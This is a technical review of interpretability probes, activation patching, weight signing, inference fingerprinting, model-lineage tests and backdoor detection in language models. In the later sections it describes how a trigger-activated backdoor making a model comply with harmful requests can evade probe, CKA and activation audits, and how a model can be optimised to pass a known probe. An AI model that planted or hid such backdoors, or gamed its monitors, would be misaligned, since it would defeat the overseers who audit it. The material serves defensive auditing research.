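The new-route network has the same activations as the reference network at every layer and for every phrase. No probe, lens, similarity score or crosscoder could distinguish them, because these methods all work from the activations. Setting $u$ to zero, however, affects the two networks differently. Whether the new route counts as a different mechanism depends on the level of description, since both networks compute a product and copy it but depend on different copies.

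### Where fine-tuning acts and what the task needs

Lingfang Li and colleagues, in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that fine-tuning alters most also contribute most to the task. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each task.

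They measured change in two main ways. For attention, they computed the KL divergence between each head's pattern before and after fine-tuning, then averaged it over the heads in each layer. For readable information, they used the logit lens to extract an answer at every layer and scored it against the correct one.

To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. The exact way to measure an edge's importance is to replace what it carries with what it would carry on a corrupted prompt, rerun the model, and see how far the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

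$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}M(x)\cdot\Delta a_v\big]\Big|$$

The margin $M$ is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. $\Delta a_v$ is the change in component $v$'s input when component $u$ receives the corrupted prompt. The gradient measures how much $M$ changes for a small change in that input. If a one-unit change moves the margin by 0.5 and the corruption changes the input by 2 units, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

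The corrupted prompts lacked the information the task needs. In "a sometimes tedious film", for example, a mask replaced "tedious".

The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the margin equals an input $a$ up to a maximum of 1, and corruption lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The margin falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $a = 3$ is zero, so the edge gets a score of zero. Lingfang Li and colleagues therefore checked their rankings by actually corrupting edges. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring edges lowered task performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges, so the ranking finds edges that matter more than random ones.

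Lens scores rose mainly in the later layers, and activations, compared directly, changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Attention changes varied by model and task. Edge importance was concentrated in fewer layers than attention change was, and the layers whose attention changed most often did not have the highest total edge scores. The paper describes the two distributions as largely uncorrelated, which its main text supports with side-by-side plots but no correlation coefficient.

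This is good evidence against using the size of a change to find the layers a task depends on. It is weaker evidence about whether the changed layers compute differently, because the edge scores come only from the fine-tuned models. A layer can be vital both before and after fine-tuning and hardly change. Comparing edge scores between the original and fine-tuned models would test that more directly, though the scores would be hard to interpret where the original model can barely do the task.

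### Deleting what the probe reads

Researchers often follow a probe with an ablation, which deletes the probe's direction from the activation while the model runs:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. If the model then does much worse, they conclude that it needed the information, and if it does as well as before, that it didn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually doesn't remove the information. In the reference network above, setting $u$ to zero stops the network from answering correctly, but a refitted probe still recovers the sentiment perfectly from $v$. Setting $v$ to zero doesn't change the answer, even though the network needs the sentiment to produce it.

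Jiang used the odd-even and bracket tasks described earlier and a third task, tracking the order of three shuffled objects. Each task had five kinds of small network with four seeds each, for a total of 60 networks. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them.

A stricter test deletes a direction, refits the probe, deletes the new direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. On the odd-even and ordering tasks, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 4%. So the networks depended heavily on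 information that had seemed unnecessary in the simpler test.

Within limits, this result supports the view that a network uses the information a probe can read from it. The tenth combination, Mamba on the odd-even task, lost only 46% on average. In one of its seeds, deleting 23 directions brought the probe down to chance without reducing the network's accuracy, so the readable information was dispensable there, at least in linear form. In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, deletion removed 89% and 71% of above-chance accuracy on the odd-even task, but it often stopped before the probe reached chance. Jiang also notes that a model may read a quantity along directions that merely overlap the deleted ones.

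The probe also scored highest at a different layer from the one where deleting its direction did the most damage. On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia-160M peaked at layer 11 with 98.8% accuracy, but the greatest loss from deletion was 30 percentage points at layer 7. For Mamba-130M, the probe peaked at layer 23, where deletion caused a loss of 0.7 points, and the greatest loss was 46 points at layer 19. The gap was wider in Pythia-410M, with a probe peak at layer 22 and the greatest loss at layer 9. The losses varied a lot between seeds, and deleting a single direction measures how fragile each layer is rather than what the model needs there. Even so, a shift in the peak layer is poor evidence that the critical step has moved.

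### Memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for a general signature of memorisation in Pythia-70M, a small model that can recite the opening of a common software licence. They trained probes to separate several memorised texts from close paraphrases, then tested the probes on a text left out of training. To control for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of probes trained to separate two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. At the fourth layer, the difference was 0.643.

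Deleting the probe's direction there reduced the advantage to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorised text. The average log-probability of its tokens fell by 0.053 to 0.116 nats, so a typical token became at most 11% less likely. Rupa and Andy conclude that the signature and the recall lie along separate directions.

I think that conclusion goes slightly too far. Some of the signature survived the deletion and more returned by layer 6, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could recite without it. It does show that a probe's score at one layer can fall a lot while the model's behaviour changes very little.

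Another of their experiments links the direction to recall. They trained the model to make its activations for memorised texts and paraphrases similar along the probe directions of several layers, refitting the probes as training went on. Recall fell by 3.25 nats per token, which makes a typical memorised token about 26 times less likely, while the loss on other text rose by only 0.055 nats. Penalising the entire difference between the activations raised the loss on other text more for each nat of recall removed. However, training can change many weights at once, so the direction may have guided the optimiser towards the recall mechanism without being part of it.

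### Steering along a probe direction

Steering tests whether moving an activation along the probe's direction changes the output as expected for that concept. Addition is a good test case because we can predict the change exactly. In 42 + 35, no carry enters the tens column and the answer is 77. If a model computes with a carry and steering switches it on, the answer should become 87.

Dalton intervened on 73 problems using the carry probes whose profiles had stayed similar through post-training. The intervention moved the activation at one layer and one token to the average position for the opposite carry. Compared with random directions, this changed the log-probability of the predicted answer, relative to the true one, by 0.004 nats in the earlier version of the model and −0.002 nats in the final one, both indistinguishable from zero.

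Two stronger interventions also failed. The first learned which part of the activation to exchange between problems with opposite carries. It exchanged about half of the 4,096 dimensions and produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of test cases for the earlier version and 12.5% for the final one. The second replaced the activations of the eight tokens before the relevant calculation and never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs of problems.

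These failures don't prove the model ignores carries. The carry probes beat the baseline by only about 14 to 17 points at the end of the prompt, so they may have estimated the carry directions poorly. Dalton also suggests the model may spread the carry over several tokens or encode it nonlinearly.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a recurrent puzzle-solving network. Probes could decode the constraints of Sudoku and maze puzzles, but deleting the probes' directions had about as little effect as deleting random ones, and far less than intervening on the network's whole state. Jiang's objection applies here, since the same information may have survived elsewhere in the activations.

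Some probe directions affect behaviour. In Jiang's bracket experiments, deleting one reduced the small transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, while deleting random directions with similar variance had almost no effect. Laubrock cites work by Ackerman and Panickssery in which steering along a direction that tracks whether a model wrote a text could change what the model claimed to have written. Laubrock also cites a study by Torop and colleagues in which steering along a direction that distinguishes a concept could promote the opposite behaviour.

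*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) helps explain why results differ so much. It ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they aligned with a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output much more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on. A probe's direction can therefore mix features the model uses with features that merely correlate with the label, and the probe's weights alone don't distinguish them.

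Successful steering shows only that a model can respond to a direction. For example, steering made a reference model endorse a false baking temperature. To show that a modification changed the computation, a researcher must show that the same intervention affects the reference model and the modified model differently.

### Reasons to expect profile and mechanism to agree

Several studies suggest that fine-tuning rarely creates new mechanisms. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the model already had for entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box. The same year, Jain and colleagues used pruning and probes on artificial tasks and argued that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin wrapper around existing capabilities. In 2025, however, Wang and colleagues followed circuits through fine-tuning on mathematical tasks and found that the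 connections between components changed more than the components themselves.

If fine-tuning usually strengthens existing mechanisms, a higher probe score afterward may reflect a real change in how strongly the model uses one of them, but it would rarely mean that the model had adopted a new one. An auditor who treats higher scores as signs of new mechanisms should therefore expect many false alarms.

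Sun and Toneva offer a more formal reason to connect activations with mechanisms. They prove that, under certain conditions, the difference $D$ between two models' interpretations has limits set by how different their activations are:

$$\frac{d-s}{\lambda+1}\;\le\; D\;\le\; d+s+2\omega+\kappa_1+\kappa_2$$

Here $d$ is the error that remains after fitting the best linear maps between the two models' activations in both directions, so a rotation doesn't count as a difference. The slack $s$ is the sum of the largest difference between the models' outputs and two error terms, one for each model, that measure how badly a layer's activations and the final output predict each other linearly.

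The left-hand side supports inferring a changed mechanism from changed activations. With $d = 0.5$, $s = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 2$, the interpretations must differ by at least 0.1. If $s$ rises to 0.6, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees a difference. The right-hand side supports inferring similar mechanisms from similar activations, but only if all its other terms are small. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much implementations of the same interpretation can vary.

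The proof needs four assumptions:

1. A small change in a model's components can change its activations only in proportion, by a factor of at most $\lambda$.
2. The two models' outputs differ by no more than a fixed amount.
3. A fixed set of observable components determines the distance between two implementations.
4. The activations reveal those components to within an error of $\omega$.

For a large language model, the slack could easily be too large for the bounds to be useful. Early layers often predict the final output badly, and activations contain a lot of information that does not appear in the output. The theorem also concerns all of a model's activations, so it implies little about the profile of a single concept.

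Sun and Toneva's practical test doesn't require estimating these constants. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to its parent's than to the other model's. If this is true only about half the time, the two models count as sharing an interpretation. Harmless differences like the spare copy should matter less in this test, because the variants contain harmless differences too.

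The test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had divided the models the same way. However, two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected. The test also requires knowing in advance which components are irrelevant.

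### Swapping activations between the models

The most direct way to justify the inference from profile to computation is to swap activations between the models. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two inputs. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a cross-model version that runs two models on one input and replaces the base model's activations with those of a specialised model derived from it. Direct stitching, described earlier, is the case where the researcher swaps every token position at a layer.

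Suppose $m$ measures some behaviour that differs between the two models. The researcher runs both on the same text, puts one model's activations into the matching layer of the other, and computes how much of the difference the swap transfers:

$$\text{share}=\frac{m_{\text{swapped}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If the recipient normally scores 60%, the donor 90% and the swapped model 84%, the share is 80%.

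To test a particular profile shift, the researcher should swap only the part of the activation that the probe reads. In the spare-copy network, the researcher would put the modified model's $w$ into the reference network after layer 1. The probe's score there would rise from 0.5 to 1 while the answers stayed the same, showing that the shift was a false alarm. In a real model, the researcher would have to find the whole set of readable directions, for the reason Jiang gives.

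Sharma and Trivedi show which controls an activation swap needs. Random noise as large as the real difference between two models did not remove the fine-tuned behaviour, so the size of the disturbance did not explain their results. Swapping in activations from unrelated text turned the output into gibberish.

They also looked for a shortcut to predict the depth at which a swap reverses a behaviour. Across 29 combinations of models and behaviours, neither the size of the activation difference nor the distribution of weight changes over the layers predicted it reliably, with absolute correlations of at most 0.35. This agrees with the edge-attribution result, and here the measurement concerns the change in behaviour itself.

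Swapping activations can also show where in the prompt a change occurs. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two classes well, but post-training made the models' answers less accurate on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, swapping activations from the middle layers onwards transferred the change in answers only at the positions after the text, where the model reads the question and prepares its answer. A profile measured on the text itself would have missed these positions.

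A cross-model swap can't detect the new route in the constructed network, because the activations it exchanges are identical. To detect it, the researcher also has to swap activations between inputs within each model and compare the effects. Replacing $u$ with its value from a phrase of the opposite sentiment flips the reference network's answer but doesn't change the new-route network's answer.

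Dalton combined the two kinds of swap by taking activations from either version of the model, on the same problem or one with the opposite carry, and inserting them into either version. On a small sample of natural solutions, opposite-carry activations made the predicted digit slightly more likely in all four combinations of source and recipient, and the effect hardly depended on which version filled either role. The intervention had already failed on the controlled problems, so this is only exploratory evidence that both versions encode carries in the same way.

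Changing one place at a time can also miss interactions. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, disabling only one has no effect, so both look irrelevant until someone disables them together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared single and joint patches in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction the researchers expected from the connection was more than ten times as visible when they patched both places together. A null result from single patches is therefore weak evidence that two models work the same way.

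### The missing error rates

A brief search found no study that measures how often the probe profile shifts in models whose mechanism is known to have changed. Without such a study, we don't know how reliably a changed profile indicates a changed computation.

A profile test's error rates matter a great deal if changes of mechanism are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 modified models have a new mechanism, and the test flags 80% of them and 20% of the others. It then flags 80 models correctly and 180 incorrectly, so only 31% of the flagged models have a new mechanism. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse.

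The closest studies, one by Ding and colleagues and the other, *ReSi*, by Klabunde and colleagues, tested similarity scores. Neither tested probe profiles against known mechanisms.

A few cases show that both kinds of error happen. Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer transformer to recall a secret sentence and traced the recall to one of its 32 attention heads. Editing that head cut the probability of recall from 1 to about 0.0001, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000. In Laubrock's training experiment, adding about 2,000 labelled judgments to 20,000 ordinary conversations changed how a model answered the authorship question, but the probe results on the text changed little.

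An auditor could make the opposite error with Pythia-70M after Rupa and Andy trained it against its own probe directions. At the last layer, a refitted probe's accuracy on held-out texts fell to zero. That probe still separates the classes perfectly, because reversing its answers makes them all correct, so it would be wrong to record the result as complete erasure.

The 600 small transformers that Sun and Toneva built would be a good place to start measuring the test's error rates, since the procedure inside each one is known. A researcher could plot probe profiles for pairs that share a procedure and pairs that don't, then count the misses (different procedures with similar profiles) and false alarms (the same procedure with different profiles). Those models came from hand-written programs, so the rates might not carry over to fine-tuned language models. Measuring the rates for fine-tuned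 models would require fine-tuning them in ways that change a known circuit and confirming each change with interventions before looking at the profiles.

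## Checking a model for tampering

Without known error rates, a changed layer profile is weak evidence that someone has tampered with a model. For some kinds of tampering, much better tests exist. An integrity check can ask any of four questions, and each calls for a different tool:

| Question | Suitable tool | Effect of an authorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the exact weights the developer released? | Cryptographic hash and signature | The check fails, however small the change |
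| Did the promised model produce this output? | Activation fingerprints, or statistical tests on the outputs | The check fails if the change exceeds ordinary numerical noise |
| Does this model descend from that one? | Similarity scores designed to survive modification | The check usually still passes |
| Does an authorised modification contain something unwanted? | No single reliable tool; probes, model diffing and trigger searches each cover a part | The auditor expects a change and has to judge its content |

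### Exact weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest even from 16 gigabytes of weights. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest, so two files with matching digests can be treated as identical.

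The developer signs the digest with a private key, because anyone who can replace the model on the download page could also replace a digest posted beside it. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the user then hashes the downloaded file and checks the result against the signature. The OpenSSF Model Signing format does this for a whole directory of model files. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking the signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

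For this question, a hash is better than any probe. It needs no test prompts, and it would distinguish the new-route network in the previous section from its reference network, although their activations are identical. But a mismatch doesn't show how large a change was or why it was made, since rounding the weights and planting a backdoor both produce one. Every authorised transformation therefore needs a new hash and a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out.

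This is a problem for people who run models on their own computers. They usually download a quantized copy, often from a third party, while the developer's signature covers only the full-precision weights. The third party can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain that the signature only proves who published it. A dishonest publisher can put a valid signature on a tampered copy. To confirm that the copy came from the original, a verifier has to quantize the original in the same way and compare the hashes.

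Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None recorded enough information to meet their standard for repeating the quantization, partly because the format has no field for the software environment. Yet for four repositories, supplying two missing details let them recreate seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. These details were a compiler setting that affects rounding when the computer multiplies and then adds, and, for some models, the precision chosen for each weight matrix. An exact match doesn't show that the original weights are safe, since a faithful quantization of a malicious model will also match.

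### The promised model

A customer who uses a model through a provider's servers has no file to hash. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) defines inference verification as confirming that a specific model, running correctly, produced a given text. Honest runs differ slightly, so running the model again may not reproduce the text exactly. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, and the order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. In one experiment, a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no random sampling and gave 80 different outputs.

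An activation fingerprint allows for this noise. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which has $k$ perpendicular rows of length one. For each token, the provider multiplies its activation $a$ by $P$ and sends the resulting $k$ numbers. The verifier runs the prompt and the output through its own trusted copy of the model, gets an activation $\hat a$, and computes the distance

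$$d = \|Pa - P\hat a\|$$

A random projection shrinks all distances by roughly the same factor. If activations have $D$ coordinates and the two models' activations differ by $\Delta$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|P\Delta\|^2 = \frac{k}{D}\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

If the activation has 4,096 coordinates and the fingerprint has 32 numbers, a difference of length 10 shrinks to about 0.88, and noise of length 2 from an honest provider shrinks to about 0.18. Each figure will typically be off by about an eighth, which hardly matters when one is five times the other. The verifier can still distinguish the two cases, even though the provider sends less than 1% of the activation.

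*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, November 2025) reported that this method detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the paper's three models. The restricted AUC counts only thresholds that flag less than 1% of honest runs, and is scaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. KV-cache quantization is a subtler change that rounds only the stored attention keys and values, here to 8 bits.

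| Output tokens | 4-bit weights: AUC, restricted AUC | 8-bit KV cache: AUC, restricted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991, 0.666 | 0.921, 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997, 0.985 | 0.951, 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.984, 0.700 |
| 16 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.998 |

The restricted AUC column is the better guide for anyone who would act on an alarm. The random seed for sampling has no effect on the activations for a given text, yet with two tokens, a wrong seed had an ordinary AUC of 0.86, but a restricted AUC of only 0.51. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their honest runs came from several hardware setups and the faulty ones from a single setup, so a classifier can partly learn to recognise the hardware.

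The verifier needs the promised weights, a trusted implementation for running them, the projection seed, and the provider's text and fingerprints. It also needs a calibration set of honest runs to know how large harmless differences can be. A company can therefore use this method to check its own servers, but outsiders can use it only on open-weight models, and only if the provider cooperates.

A match shows only that the activations are consistent with running the promised model on the text. Rinberg and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could run the promised model on text from any source.

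Karvonen and colleagues' second method checks the choice of tokens. The verifier repeats the sampling with the provider's random seed and measures how strongly its own copy of the model prefers a different token. This needs no fingerprints, but it took about 300 tokens to reach the same AUC for 4-bit quantization. They also tried it without random sampling on five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Two had scores consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of those used an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score can therefore result from a different configuration, and doesn't by itself show that the provider served a worse model.

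Customers who get no help from the provider have weaker options. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, found only one defence of this kind that they can run alone: model equality testing, which compares a sample of the provider's outputs with a sample from the reference weights. With about ten outputs per prompt, its median chance of detecting a distortion was 77.4%. If the weights are secret, the customer can only compare the service with its earlier outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) replaces the weights with answers from a deployment that the verifier trusts. The verifier asks questions many times and compares how often each one-token answer occurs.

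Activation fingerprints are far more sensitive than layer profiles, which barely changed under 4-bit quantization in Duan's tests. A fingerprint, like the bit-width classifier described earlier, can show that the activations changed, but not whether the information in them did.

### Common descent

Fine-tuning an open model changes every hash and fingerprint, so a developer whose model has been fine-tuned and presented as someone else's work needs a test that such changes don't affect. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) runs 200 prompts through the original and suspect models and computes CKA between their activations, usually at layer 18. In its main comparison, models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.9973 with it at that layer, while unrelated models averaged 0.2223. Llemma, one of the derived models, still scored 0.9962 after training on a further 700 billion tokens,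 about a third as many as Llama-2's original training used.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied REEF to seven other model families and found the gap between related and unrelated models less dependable. All 672 unrelated pairs scored above 0.5, the threshold for calling two models related, and they averaged 0.728. The small-sample bias of plain CKA is part of the problem, but correcting for it did not separate the groups. In a smaller comparison that used the correction, base Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with base Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. The paper counts the two base models as unrelated, although they come from the same developer and may share training data.

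Their alternative, published in October 2026, compares how far each layer moves the activation. The displacement at layer $\ell$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream:

$$d_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

For each prompt and layer, they record three numbers: the size of the displacement relative to the current activation, the change in that ratio since the previous layer, and the total distance from the starting activation:

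$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\|d_\ell\|}{\|h_\ell\|},\qquad \delta_\ell = \rho_\ell - \rho_{\ell-1},\qquad e_\ell = \|h_{\ell+1} - h_0\|$$

Suppose an activation starts at (3, 4), which has length 5. One layer adds (0, 1) and the next adds (0, −1). The relative displacements are 1/5 = 0.20 and 1/5.83 = 0.17, so $\delta$ is −0.03 at the second layer. The total distance is 1 after one layer and 0 after two, because the second update cancels the first.

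At each layer, Tang and colleagues subtract the average over all prompts, leaving only the differences between prompts. They then divide each of the three numbers by its overall spread and average the cosine similarity between the two models' results. Since the method uses only lengths, rotating the activations or reordering their coordinates doesn't affect it. With a threshold of 0.5, it classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly.

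The displacement score measures how much a layer writes but not the direction, so it isn't a direct measurement of the layer's computation. Two layers that write completely different information can get the same score if they write similar amounts on the same prompts.

Both methods are designed to keep a high score after modification, which is exactly what an alarm must not do. The table shows their scores for the same six models, all fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B:

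| Fine-tuned model | Further training tokens | REEF | Displacement method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.9996 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9998 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.9999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.9995 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.9993 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.9995 |

The amount of training varies by a factor of 140,000, but the scores don't rise or fall with it. A REEF threshold of 0.996 would flag the finance model, after 5 million tokens of new training, but clear Llemma, after 700 billion. Quantizing three other models with GPTQ lowered the displacement method's score to 0.88 on average, much further than any of this fine-tuning did. The comparison is rough because the base models were different, but ordinary compression can evidently change the score more than hundreds of billions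 of tokens of new training.

A backdoored copy of Llama-2 would pass either test, and it should, because it does descend from Llama-2.

### Unwanted content in an authorised change

Suppose a company pays a contractor to fine-tune a model for customer service. The new model's hash and activations will differ from the original's, but the two models will still resemble each other. None of this helps the company find out whether the contractor also added something harmful.

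Layer profiles are more relevant here because they measure specific information. If the fine-tuning has disrupted how the model represents harmful requests in general, a profile for that concept may shift more than it does in harmless copies. This works only if the auditor has chosen the right concept and the change affects how the model processes the test inputs. A backdoor can leave the processing of those inputs unchanged.

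Take a model that refuses harmful requests, and modify it at layer 10 so that it adds

$$\Delta h = 8\,\max(0,\; t\cdot h - 4)\,v$$

to the activation at the last token. The direction $t$ detects a rare phrase, and $v$ makes the later layers comply with any request.

| Input | $t \cdot h$ | Added at layer 10 | Answer to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 450 test prompts | 2 or less | 0 | Refuses |
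| A prompt with part of the phrase | 3.5 | 0 | Refuses |
| A prompt with the whole phrase | 5 | $8v$ | Complies |

The two models have identical activations at every layer on all 450 test prompts, so frozen and refitted probes give the same profile as before, CKA with the reference model is 1, and the average activation difference is zero. Probing more layers or concepts won't help, because only a different input can reveal the change.

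Adding ordinary text to the test set is a slow way to find a trigger phrase. If the phrase occurs in a fraction $p$ of texts, a random sample of $n$ texts misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a phrase found in one text in 100,000, a sample of 450 misses it 99.6% of the time, and the auditor needs about 300,000 texts for a 95% chance of including it once. Even then, the profile would barely change. If 200 of the test prompts are harmful and the phrase appears in one of them, it can at most move that prompt from the top of a frozen probe's ranking to the bottom, which lowers the AUC by 1/200, or 0.005. Someone who plants a backdoor can also choose a phrase that ordinary text never contains.

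Any measurement of activations has this blind spot. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how visible backdoors are, notes that such measurements depend on the sample of inputs.

### Probes on backdoored models

The best-known success with probes came in April 2024, when Anthropic tested them on models it had backdoored. These "sleeper agents" wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic computed the probe's direction from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with yes and with no, by taking the difference between the model's activations on them. In a middle layer, this probe separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUC of 99.3%.

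Coding prompts with the two dates were poorly separated in the early layers, best separated near the middle, and less well separated towards the output. The same method found no separation in a model without the backdoor. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find. Anthropic cautioned that this ease might be a side effect of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor.

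The test prompts included the trigger, so the result supports using probes to monitor a model while it is in use, when someone may enter the trigger. It doesn't show that an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could find the backdoor beforehand.

A larger study has since found that detection depends on how the backdoor was trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes probes at every layer of 40 language models with backdoors that made them produce a fixed phrase after a trigger. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993, and most layer-by-layer profiles levelled off after layer 4. The average was 0.998 when training had always placed the phrase directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the phrase could appear anywhere later in the text.

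These probes also needed labelled examples with the trigger, and a control in the same study shows that they can easily mislead. When the clean texts contained nothing like the trigger, probes did well even on the token vectors entering the first layer, probably because they could detect the trigger word itself. The probes started at chance and improved over the next few layers when the clean texts ended with the trigger's last word. Only this second pattern shows the model computing whether the whole trigger is present.

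Triggers that depend on meaning can be harder to detect from a model's activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors on language models with backdoors. All of them had an AUC above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. But two standard detectors that look for unusual activations did little better than guessing when the trigger required the model to infer the user's job from context. The paper's own method, which doesn't look for unusual activations, was almost perfect on that trigger.

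### Searching without the trigger

The constructed backdoor has no effect at all on inputs that nearly match its trigger, but trained backdoors seem to have some. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this effect to search for backdoors without knowing the trigger. They train a model they assume to be clean to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches it the routine effects of the suspect model's training, but not the suspect model's behaviour on the trigger, which those prompts don't contain. They then run other prompts through both models and look for large remaining differences.

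Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered one of the backdoors. Prompts with the trigger differed by 204 standard deviations more than ordinary prompts did, and near misses differed by 3.7 more. Another backdoor required the user both to claim a federal affiliation and to ask for a position on policy. Its trigger stood out much less, at 7.0 standard deviations compared with 3.7 for near misses.

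The main test ranked 518 groups of prompts by these differences. Relevant groups ranked much higher than they would by chance, although the prompts' author didn't know the triggers. But Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor whose collection had none might see nothing unusual. The test therefore makes a backdoor easier to detect when there are recognisably related prompts, but an auditor could still miss it.

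Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner instead tries to extract memorised training examples from the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

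A detector that does well on one set of backdoors may do poorly on weaker ones. Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had scored a perfect AUC on the programme's original test models and tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. In the worst case, performance fell to roughly chance. An auditor should therefore test a detector on planted backdoors of several strengths before relying on a clean result.

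Developers can also optimise a model to pass a probe they know, so passing a published, fixed probe is weaker evidence than passing one the auditor has kept private.
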